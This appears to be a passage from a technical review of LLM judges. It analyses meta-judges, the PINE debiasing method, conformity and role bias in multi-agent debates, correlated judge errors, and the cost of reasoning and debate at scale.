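Feng and colleagues also have some evidence that noise does not explain all of the instability. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 left Qwen3-4B's rate on the hard set at about 38% when it judged alone. If random word choice caused much of a single judge's instability, the higher temperature should have raised that rate. They did not repeat this check with the debates, where a chance difference in one message can affect every message after it.

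### Meta-judges

Ma and colleagues also tried three models as meta-judges, which read independent verdicts without any debate. The pools held two to four verdicts, shuffled so that their order would not favour one of them. These are the consistency rates for order with all four models in the pool:

| Meta-judge | Dataset | Judging alone | Selecting one of four verdicts | Writing its own after reading four |
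|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CALM | 0.793 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CALM | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MT-Bench | 0.821 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CALM | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.859 |

Across all pool sizes and both modes, order consistency was about the same as for the meta-judge model alone. Consistency was 1.1 points lower under padding and 2.6 points lower under a majority claim, but these losses are far smaller than those from debate. Pools of two did about 2 points worse than a single judge across the four alterations, and larger pools did roughly as well as the single judge.

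The improvement for larger pools is less certain than it appears in the table. Meta-judges that wrote their own verdicts after reading four others improved by 2.7 points on order bias, with a p-value of 0.046. This was the only significant improvement in 24 such tests, and a p-value that close to 0.05 could easily occur by chance once in 24 tests.

Part of GPT-4o-mini's gain may also come from the other models' verdicts. On MT-Bench, its rate of 0.819 is no better than that of DeepSeek-V3, a member of the pool, on its own. On CALM's pairs, its 0.854 is higher than any single judge's rate, so copying the most consistent judge can't fully explain that result. A majority vote on the same four verdicts might have done as well without the extra call. On their own data, Feng and colleagues found that combining the independent verdicts of three strong models cut order changes on the hard set from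 25.0% for the best member to 24.5%. With three weaker models, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%.

### PINE as a critic

If a biased critic makes a judge worse, removing the critic's bias might help. Ma and colleagues tried this with PINE, a method from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) that makes a model's output independent of the order in which it receives the answers.

The order of the answers affects an ordinary language model in two ways. The model processes text in one direction, so it can use answer A when processing answer B, but not the reverse. It also marks every token with its position in the prompt. PINE lets the model use each answer when processing the other, though within an answer the model still processes each word using only the words before it. PINE also assigns positions to the answers by an importance score, calculated from how strongly the model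 attends to each, instead of by their order in the prompt. Swapping the answers therefore changes neither the model's internal state nor its output.

PINE requires no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internals, which rules out closed commercial judges. By design, it also does nothing to reduce length bias. In a pilot, summing the importance scores replaced position bias with length bias, perhaps because longer answers have more tokens to sum.

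PINE ran on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model, and criticised two judges. The last column shows the same judges debating themselves.

| Judge | Dataset | Alone | PINE, round 1 | PINE, round 2 | PINE, round 3 | Itself as critic, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CALM | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.727 |
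| Llama 3.3 70B | CALM | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.690 |

Order consistency rose in every round, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that an unbiased critic repairs the debate. However, their table of PINE results starts at round 1 and omits the rates for the judges alone. Compared with those rates, GPT-4o-mini finished 3.8 and 2.2 points higher on the two datasets. Llama gained less than a point on MT-Bench and finished 3.5 points lower on CALM's pairs after three rounds of unbiased criticism.

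PINE did far less harm than the ordinary critics, but this may be because it uses a different underlying model, Qwen1.5, rather than because it ignores order. Ma and colleagues did not test Qwen1.5 as a critic without PINE. It is an older model and may write weaker objections that the judge can safely ignore. When they added PINE's verdict to a meta-judge's pool, the meta-judge selected it less often than chance would predict, and order consistency barely changed. If the judge mostly ignored PINE's objections, consistency would stay close to its starting level, and all four final rates are within 4 points of that level.

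PINE isn't fully independent of order in a debate either. It treats the two answers alike, but its prompt also contains an evaluation that an ordinary judge wrote after reading the answers in one order.

### Studies in which discussion reduced position bias

Li, Patel and Du (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *PRD*. Two reviewer models judged a pair of answers separately, then discussed them for up to four turns. On questions from Reddit, each with one answer by a person and one by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3's answer 73.7% of the time when it came first and 59.5% when it came second. After discussions with other reviewers, the figures were 67.1% and 58.6%, so the gap shrank from 14.2 points to about 8.5. The gaps for Claude and GPT-4 started below 2 points and also shrank.

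The set has only 140 questions. Human preferences differed slightly between the two orders, which suggests that the two figures cover different questions. If so, the standard error of each gap is around 8 points or more, and the reduction for GPT-3.5 could be due to chance.

Even if the drop in bias that Li, Patel and Du found is real, it doesn't contradict the debate results, because they measured an average lean, while Ma and colleagues measured consistency on each pair. Noise shrinks the average lean but also makes verdicts less consistent, as it does for single judges. A discussion that only made the reviewers' verdicts noisier could therefore appear as less bias in the first study and more in the second. Mixing different models as reviewers can also shrink the average lean. GPT-3.5 leaned towards the first answer while Claude and GPT-4 leaned towards the second, so their biases partly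 cancelled when they influenced one another.

Li, Patel and Du also used different instructions, asking reviewers to read each other's reviews and decide whether to change their preference, without requiring them to object. When GPT-4 went first in a disagreement, it never changed its preference. Accuracy rose from 72.9% for GPT-4 alone to 74.3% after it led a discussion with Claude, a difference of two questions.

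*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes relevant to the same argument, but it measures how often verdicts are correct. Several models score each verdict against a rubric, and the system keeps only verdicts that score at least 4.5 out of 5. On JudgeBench, 61.7% of GPT-4o-mini's original verdicts were correct, and the share was about 15.6 points higher among the verdicts kept. Discarding doubtful verdicts is useful when a pipeline can do without them, but this result doesn't show whether the kept verdicts would stay the same if the order of the answers were swapped.

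The largest reported gain in consistency comes from Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores their arguments, and jurors with different personas read the transcript and vote. All the roles used GPT-4-Turbo. These are the results on MT-Bench:

| Jury | Same verdict after swapping | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
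| One juror, no persona | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 83.2% | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 90.1% | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 94.8% | 85.1% |

The gains follow the size of the jury and, to a lesser extent, the personas. The jurors never discuss the case with one another, so at that stage they are a voting panel. The single juror scored 72.5%, the same accuracy Harrasse and colleagues give for an ordinary judge with no debate. If that juror read the advocates' arguments, they made no difference to its accuracy. If it didn't, moving to five jurors adds both the debate and four extra votes, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

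Voting alone could explain much of the rise in consistency. In CALM's position test, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdicts nearly as often on an identical rerun as after the answers were swapped, so most of the changes may have been noise. A majority vote of five would remove much of that noise. Comparing the debate results with the votes of five jurors who judge the same answers without hearing any advocates would show what the debate adds.

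## Why debating judges can agree on a biased verdict

In Ma and colleagues' debates, consistency fell mostly in the first round, and later rounds did not restore it. Debaters can agree on a biased verdict because a role prompt pushes their scores in one direction, because they move towards the majority's choice, or because they all made the same mistake before the debate began.

### Strict and lenient roles

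Designers often give debaters opposing roles so that they have something to disagree about. Song and colleagues tested how such roles affect scores, using GPT-4o-mini, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. Each model scored 600 Korean essays on content, organisation and expression, and 700 English news summaries on four criteria, including coherence. All scores ran from 1 to 5, and human raters had scored the same texts.

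In the main debate, one copy of the model was strict and the other lenient. For essays, the strict copy was told to assume the essay had flaws and to give at most 3 on any criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient copy was told to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. The two copies scored each text separately, then debated for four rounds, and the final score was the average of their scores.

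The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over the six models. This is the typical distance from the human score, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Condition | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Mean score, essays | Mean score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
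| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.498 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Two neutral debaters | 0.733 | 0.687 | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient debaters | 0.935 | 0.813 | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Strict and lenient debaters, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 | 2.77 | 3.67 |

The discussion favoured the strict side. If the two roles had offset each other, the final scores would have been halfway between those of the strict and lenient judges, at about 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries, but both were lower. GPT-4o-mini's average essay score fell from 3.08 before the exchange to 2.45 at the end. Gemma 3 27B's stayed near 3.5, and its error was almost the same as when it judged alone.

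Song and colleagues report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. But they measured both effects from the human average, and the single judge already scored below that average. Relative to the single judge, the strict prompt lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the strict prompt lowered scores by 0.26 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.29. The lenient prompt therefore had a considerable effect, yet the debate still moved towards the strict judge. One possible reason is that a critic can nearly always find a real flaw in a text, and the lenient judge was instructed to accept criticism it could verify.

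The strict role is itself a source of prompt-induced bias, since it lowered the average score for the same essays by more than half a point. A strict prompt might be legitimate if someone wanted a harsher scale, but the aim here was to match the human raters. The critic in Ma and colleagues' debates had a similar built-in bias, since it always had to object.

### Separating roles from numbers

Song and colleagues tested whether seeing low numbers had also pulled the lenient judge's scores down, since people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. They hid each judge's scores from the other and replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder. If anchoring had caused the damage, this should have reduced the error, but the error rose on both tasks. The final gap between the two judges also grew, from 0.176 to 0.385 on essays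 and from 0.076 to 0.224 on summaries. Seeing the numbers seems to have helped the judges coordinate.

Removing the roles helped much more. Two neutral debaters, who still saw each other's scores, had an error close to the single judge's. Song and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from the roles rather than the interaction.

That is less clear for rankings. On essays, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.504 for the single judge and 0.499 for the strict judge alone, so strictness lowered the scores but barely changed their order. The correlation fell to 0.451 with two neutral debaters and to 0.424 with strict and lenient debaters. Discussion seems to have made the ranking of essays worse even without opposing roles, which would matter for a leaderboard. On summaries, neutral debate reduced the correlation only from 0.458 to 0.447.

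The comparison on summaries may also overstate the benefit of neutral debate, because the single judge there was prompted as a "strict and consistent evaluator", while the neutral debaters were prompted to be neither strict nor lenient. Results varied between models too. Neutral debate reduced Qwen3.5 27B's error on both tasks but raised Gemma 3 12B's error on essays from 0.643 to 1.035.

Pairs that used different models as the strict and lenient judges had higher errors than Gemma 3 27B alone, which had an error of 0.528 on essays and 0.414 on summaries. The best mixed pair, with Gemma 3 12B as the strict judge and the 27B model as the lenient one, had errors of 0.639 and 0.505. With Qwen3.5 9B as the strict judge, the errors were 1.143 and 0.877. All the mixed pairs kept the opposing roles, so the experiment does not show how two different models would do with neutral prompts.

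### A model of conformity

Even debaters with identical, neutral instructions can reach a biased consensus if they tend to copy one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Each judge's verdict counts as +1 or −1, and m is the average verdict, so m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 means that every judge chose the first option. From one round to the next,

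m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + h + g) / T] + noise

The terms are:

- λ is conformity, the strength of the pull that each other judge's verdict exerts.
- z is the number of other judges whose verdicts each judge reads.
- h is the pull towards the right answer.
- g is the pull of a bias that all the judges share (Okawa writes it as ±γ/2).
- T is randomness, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature.

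Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1 and barely changes small inputs. If h and g are negligible and the judges are nearly evenly split, each round therefore multiplies their lean by λz/T. A factor below 1 makes the lean fade, while a factor above 1 makes it grow until nearly all the judges agree. With only a few judges, noise makes the transition between these outcomes gradual.

Suppose six judges each read the other five, with T = 1, no pull towards the right answer, and a slight shared bias of g = 0.05. At first, 52.5% of verdicts go the biased way. If λ is 0.1, λz/T is 0.5 and the share settles at about 55%. Raising λ to 0.3 makes λz/T 1.5, and the share reaches about 90% by the seventh round before settling at 94%.

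The equation treats h and g alike, so conformity amplifies whichever is stronger, which helps a group that leans towards the right answer but harms one that leans towards a bias. Low temperature can also produce agreement without any conformity. With λ at zero and T at 0.02, the same slight bias gives m = 0.99, because copies of one model share the same most probable option and nearly always choose it. Evidence for conformity therefore has to come from changes after the first round.

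### Okawa's experiments

Okawa first used tasks with no right answer. Groups of models chose between two meaningless symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Okawa could add a bias by making one answer more likely in the model's output. At low temperatures, even a weak bias made the groups nearly unanimous, and the groups agreed less when each member read fewer of the others' answers.

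Fitting the equation to the debates about Jane and John gave a positive conformity parameter, λ, for DeepSeek and some of the Llama and Qwen models, but a negative one for the GPT models. A negative λ means that a judge moves away from the majority, which can't produce a biased consensus in this equation. Conformity as the equation defines it may therefore explain little of the agreement among GPT models.

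For the judging test, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4 compared 148 pairs of MT-Bench answers in seven-round debates. Each pair had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The bias was self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds and agreed less with human labels. Higher temperatures weakened the effect.

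The judges in this test could return only the label of the better answer, so they saw one another's choices but no arguments. A debate with written reasons might have a different result. Self-preference is also hard to separate from quality, because GPT-4 usually wrote the better answer. In one later run, the judges scored 0.89 for self-preference and still agreed with human labels at a rate of 0.87. The GPT-3.5 groups are better evidence of harm, since favouring their own model usually meant choosing the weaker answer. Okawa did not test order or length bias, though the equation would apply to any bias that shifts all the judges' choices in the same direction.

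Mixing models weakened the consensus in the synthetic task. As Okawa varied the added bias, groups of three identical models ended with average choices between −0.7 and 0.5, while a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the equation, the consensus weakens because the models react to the same majority with different strengths and have different biases of their own, so they don't all shift together.

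The judging experiment mixed temperatures instead of models, so whether mixing models reduces bias in judging debates is still untested. Ten judges at temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7 scored 0.876 for self-preference and 0.878 for agreement with human labels. A group at 1.5 scored 0.895 and 0.869. Both differences are within the margins of error.

### How much of the agreement is conformity

Judges also change their verdicts when someone asks them to look again, and that can look like conformity. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, separated the two with seven models from seven providers, which judged whether programs were correct. Running each program against a full set of tests gave the right answer. The judges first voted without seeing each other's verdicts, then decided again under different conditions. These are the results for the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every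 condition:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Nothing from the other judges | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

About four-fifths of the rise in agreement came from judges taking a second look with no information about the other judges, so most of the apparent consensus did not require a debate. Seeing the other judges' real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing their reasons as well added another 4.

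Shu also reports that 89.5% of changed verdicts in the random condition moved towards the random majority, and interprets this as judges following the crowd. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the random majorities were "correct" when there was no tie. Judges that became more willing to accept a program on a second look would have produced the same pattern. Drawing the random verdicts evenly from "correct" and "incorrect" would have made a better test.

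The debate removed disagreement among the judges as a useful warning that a verdict might be wrong. On 291 programs that Shu followed through three rounds of debate, accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. Afterwards, the judges were wrong on 22, all unanimously. The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu dropped any program for which a judge's response was unreadable, which happened more often on contested programs.

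*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of conformity in a similar experiment, along with some benefit. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice exam questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed on a second look without seeing the other copies' answers. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the model saw what the others had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

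When Hao and colleagues chose the four peers' answers themselves, accuracy rose from 14.0% with one correct peer to 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct judge would therefore rarely persuade a group that shares a bias, at least if judging resembles answering exam questions. Overall, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after the copies read each other's reasoning, the same as after they reconsidered alone.

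A judge that gives in to the other judges may not have changed its internal assessment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes agents that recalled a fact in two steps and then saw scripted peers all give the same wrong answer. In three of four models, the internal activity of agents that gave in still contained the original intermediate step, though strongly in only one. This is another reason to doubt that a unanimous debate contains several separate opinions, although a model can represent a fact internally without believing it.

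### Errors the judges already share

A debate also can't correct a mistake unless at least one judge avoids it. Kohli's estimate that nine judges carry about two votes' worth of independent information, which Bellibatlu and colleagues cite when they group related judges, shows how often that condition may fail. The estimate comes from a standard formula for averages. If n judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

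(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent judges it would be σ²/n, so n correlated judges are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding judges helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
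| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The third row shows Kohli's nine judges, which had a correlation of 0.39. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts, or 9.1%, went against the majority of human labels. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all give the same wrong label. A debate on any of these 51 items would have started with no judge holding the correct label.

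Choosing judges from different developers did not help much in Kohli's test. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different developers and about 0.436 between models from the same one. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different developers. A panel with the best model from each of seven developers had an effective size of 1.93, slightly below the 2.1 expected from the average correlation. Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

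More accurate judges may share even more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three judges were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the value in the last row. A few mislabeled pairs in the benchmark could explain some of this correlation, because strong judges will tend to make the same "error" on them, and such pairs make up a larger share of the errors when real mistakes are rare. The study did not identify the cause.

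Effective size also does not predict accuracy, because adding weaker judges makes a panel's errors more varied but also more numerous. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six frontier judges with five small open ones, the panel had an effective size of 3.8 votes, nearly three times that of the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. The trio's majority vote was still more accurate on RewardBench, at 93.3% against 91.5%. On 300 safety pairs, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

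### Choosing roles, models and the moment to vote

Neutral roles are the safer default for scoring, since Song and colleagues' neutral debaters came much closer to the human scores than the strict and lenient pair did. This is consistent with ChatEval, where different roles seemed essential, because its personas, such as a psychologist and a scientist, differed in what they looked for and did not push scores up or down. A team that wants disagreement can get it from random sampling or different models without telling any judge to be harsh.

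The case for using different models is mixed. Different models reached a weaker consensus in Okawa's synthetic task, and a panel of them can balance preferences that depend on the model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families each favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

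However, mixing model families does not reliably remove a bias that comes from the prompt. In the same study, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. If order made no difference and each call were independent, a judge that picks a given answer with probability p would reverse its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Order must therefore have affected the verdicts, so a mixed panel still needs order swapping.

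The evidence most strongly supports recording each judge's first verdict before it sees any other. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 90.9% of items when the first verdicts were unanimous and on 63.1% when they were not. A team can therefore use disagreement to choose which comparisons to send to a person or check in some other way. Shu tried one such check by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this corrected the majority verdict on two programs. After one round of debate, it corrected none, because so few panels were still split closely enough for one vote to change the majority.

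Two programs are too few to show how much the check would help in general. When the votes are recorded matters more, and Shu's second-look result shows that this has to happen before the judges reconsider, even on their own. Checking first verdicts can't catch every error, because the judges were already unanimous on 8 of the 24 programs that Shu's panel got wrong before the debate.

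## What reasoning and debate cost at scale

The cost of running a judge depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes. Providers usually charge several times more for a written token than for a read one, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its output one token at a time. For a whole dataset,

cost = comparisons × orders × calls × (tokens read + w × tokens written)

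where w is the price of a written token relative to a read one, and the token counts are averages per call.

The number of comparisons is often the easiest part to cut. Comparing ten models with one another on 500 questions takes 22,500 comparisons, while comparing each with a fixed baseline takes 5,000. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. That took 450,000 judgements, which matches ten judges comparing 45 pairs of answers per prompt, with each pair shown in both orders.

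Reasoning increases the tokens written. Debate increases the number of calls and also the tokens read in each call, because every turn rereads the discussion so far. In *iMAD* (2025), a debate system for answering questions, each debater's prompt contains a running log of the first answer, the arguments and the judge's output from all previous rounds. If the original prompt has L tokens and each of n turns adds T more, the total read is

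nL + T × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the number of turns more than doubles the cost of a debate.

### A worked example

Suppose a comparison has 1,500 input tokens, and the judge writes 5 tokens for a bare verdict or 400 for a reasoned one. Suppose also that reading a token costs one unit and writing one costs five. These numbers are illustrative, and real prompts and prices vary widely.

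| Procedure, one order | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 1 | 1,500 | 5 | 1,525 |
| Reasoned verdict | 1 | 1,500 | 400 | 3,500 |
| Judge and critic, three rounds | 7 | 18,900 | 2,800 | 32,900 |

The debate follows the design that Ma and colleagues tested, in which the judge gives a verdict and then the critic and the judge each speak three times. The input grows from 1,500 tokens in the first call to 1,900 in the second and 3,900 in the seventh. The debate takes seven times as many calls as a single reasoned verdict but costs 9.4 times as much.

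Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders takes 20,000 calls with a single judge and 140,000 with debate. The total is 30.5 million units for verdicts alone, 70 million for verdicts with reasoning, and 658 million for debates.

Some providers discount recently processed input, which makes rereading cheaper. But even if rereading were free, the debate would cost 17,900 units, about five times as much as one reasoned verdict. Even without debate, one call to a reasoning model would cost as much as all seven calls in the example if its hidden trace were about 6,300 tokens long.

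Larger debates use far more units. If seven judges each give a first verdict and then debate for five rounds, they make 42 calls. When they read only the latest round's responses, this uses 245,000 units, ten times as many as a vote on their first verdicts. The design that Hu and colleagues used would need at most this many, because its debates end as soon as all the judges agree.

### Measured compute and prices

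Jayarao and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations that each of their methods needed. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B, averaged over the four RewardBench categories and compared with the same model with reasoning off:

| Method | Compute | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 1.28 times | 4.9 |
| Reference answer | 1.42 times | 6.2 |
| Reasoning on | 1.82 times | 10.5 |
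| Majority of three runs | 3.00 times | 0.9 |
| Seven worked examples | 8.16 times | 4.5 |

The worked examples are expensive because the judge processes them again with every pair, although a discount for repeated input would reduce the cost. The figure for reference answers seems to exclude the cost of generating them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 1.82-fold increase in compute from reasoning is small partly because of the baseline. With reasoning off, the judge used 18 to 30% as much compute for writing as for reading. A judge that wrote only a letter would have used almost none for writing, so the baseline was probably writing explanations too. Reasoning would take about 2.3 times the compute of a judge that read the same prompts and wrote only a verdict.

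Compute also differs from price, because reading and writing a token take a similar number of operations but providers charge more for writing. At the five-to-one price ratio in the worked example, the 1.82 for compute becomes roughly 3.2 for price. The paper gives the same absolute reading compute for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which can't be right, so only the ratios in this study are usable.

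The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Reasoning used 1.47 times the compute for a gain of one point in ordinary chat, and 2.45 times the compute for a gain of 19 points in maths and coding. On safety questions, the rubric that outperformed reasoning also used less compute.

Soumik reports that judging a pair in both orders with the combined prompt cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about $10 and $150 for 10,000 pairs. Gemini also agreed with human labels slightly more often. The choice of model changed the cost by a factor of about 15, whereas adding reasoning in the worked example raises the cost of a verdict by a factor of 2.3.

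Soumik lists the baseline, the rubric and step-by-step reasoning all as "1×" because the label refers to the number of calls, not tokens. The baseline already asked for some reasoning, so the difference in tokens may have been small here. A team that now collects verdicts without reasoning would probably see a larger increase in tokens.

### What the same budget could buy

In the worked example, running a debate in both orders uses 65,800 units per pair, enough for 18 separate reasoned verdicts, nine in each order. Researchers usually compare debate with a single judge or with one vote per debater, both of which use far fewer units.

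*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* compares voting with debate, though on questions with known answers rather than on judging. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro either voted once, using three calls, or debated for five rounds, using 15. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the vote scored 94.4% and the debate 93.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both scored 99.0%. The 12 extra calls did not improve accuracy on either set, although the scores were so close to the maximum that debate had little room to help.

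Order swapping takes two bare verdicts, one in each order. Together they use 3,050 units in the example, less than the 3,500 for a single reasoned verdict. Swapping shows directly whether order affected the verdict, while reasoning may correct mistakes unrelated to order. If the main worry is position bias, swapping is the better method to try first, at least for a pipeline that can use ties.

Repeated runs are not always worth the extra compute. Jayarao and colleagues' three-run vote tripled the compute but raised accuracy by less than a point. Splitting the runs between the two orders, as Wang, Li and colleagues did, takes no more compute and probably helps more.

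A small panel of different models costs as much as all its members combined and may still do worse than the best of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of three language models on seven test sets with graded scales. On four of them, the median was less accurate than the best comparable single judge, although only one of these gaps, 4.4 points, was statistically significant. A team needs labelled data to know which judge is best, so without labels a panel can still be worthwhile because it reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

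### Corrections after judging

Some remedies work on verdicts that a team has already collected. Soumik mentions length-controlled win rates, a correction for verbosity bias that requires no further calls to the judge. A simple version fits a curve to the verdicts,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d))

where d is how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, a reflects everything else about the model, and b is the effect of length. Setting d to zero gives the win rate that the curve predicts for answers of equal length. If a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and the model's answers are always one unit longer, its win rate is 62% before the correction and 52% after it.

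This can correct a leaderboard but not a single verdict. It can also overcorrect, because longer answers sometimes win by containing more useful information, and the curve can't separate that from a preference for padding unless it includes a measure of quality.

Zhang and colleagues' method, UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), corrects differences between judges. It builds on the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game:

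new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Normally K is fixed and the result is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and replaces the result with a fraction. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question, which helps it detect a judge that prefers answers like its own. Zhang and colleagues trained the network, without human labels, to pull each judge's ratings towards the ten judges' average.

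On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread of ratings between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But simply averaging the ten judges' ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a team that already has ratings from ten judges would do better to average them. UDA makes more sense for a team that has a trained network and wants to run only one judge, though that judge must write its own answer to each question as well as judge the pairs.

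Judges can also agree more without becoming more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the spread between judges shrank slightly further, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. They did not test UDA on answer order or padding. They acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, the average will be skewed toward them, and UDA may reinforce that preference.

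### Stopping a debate early

Once verdicts stop changing, further debate only adds cost. Hu and colleagues' statistical rule stopped debates after an average of about five rounds, instead of the full ten, across their 22 combinations of model and dataset. This cuts the number of calls by almost half at most, since some debates would have ended early anyway when the judges agreed. Even with the rule, debate costs several times as much as the vote and outperformed it by an average of only 0.3 points.

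*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* shows when early stopping works and when it backfires. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also one of the three debaters, gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the debaters agree. The rule adds up

log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

where f₁ is the distribution of scores in debates that reached the right answer, and f₀ is the distribution in debates that reached a wrong one. The debate stops when the sum goes above 2.94 or below −2.94, or after eight rounds. The limits correspond to target error rates of 5%.

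| Questions | Procedure | Calls per question | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote | 3.0 | 99.0% | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 15.0 | 99.0% | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Early stopping | 4.1 | 97.0% | 12.1 |
| MMLU | One vote | 3.0 | 94.4% | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 15.0 | 93.8% | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Early stopping | 32.0 | 94.2% | 116.1 |

On the maths problems, early stopping used 3.7 times fewer calls than five rounds of debate. Accuracy fell by two points, which could be chance. On MMLU, early stopping more than doubled the number of calls. The debaters agreed almost completely, with average agreement scores of 0.93 when they were right and 0.95 when they were wrong, so the sum hardly moved and nearly every debate ran for all eight rounds. Each round also needed a fourth call for the agreement score.

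The rule needs labelled examples to estimate the two distributions. The 40 examples per task were enough to reveal the problem with MMLU, so a team could run this check before paying for the full set. The paper's JudgeBench results come from a simulation, and nobody has shown that the rule saves money on real judging.

### Sending only some pairs to a costlier judge

Most comparisons in a large set may be easy. A cheap judge can decide those and pass the rest to an expensive one, an arrangement known as a cascade. If the cheap judge costs c₁ per pair, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of the pairs goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

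c₁ + e × c₂

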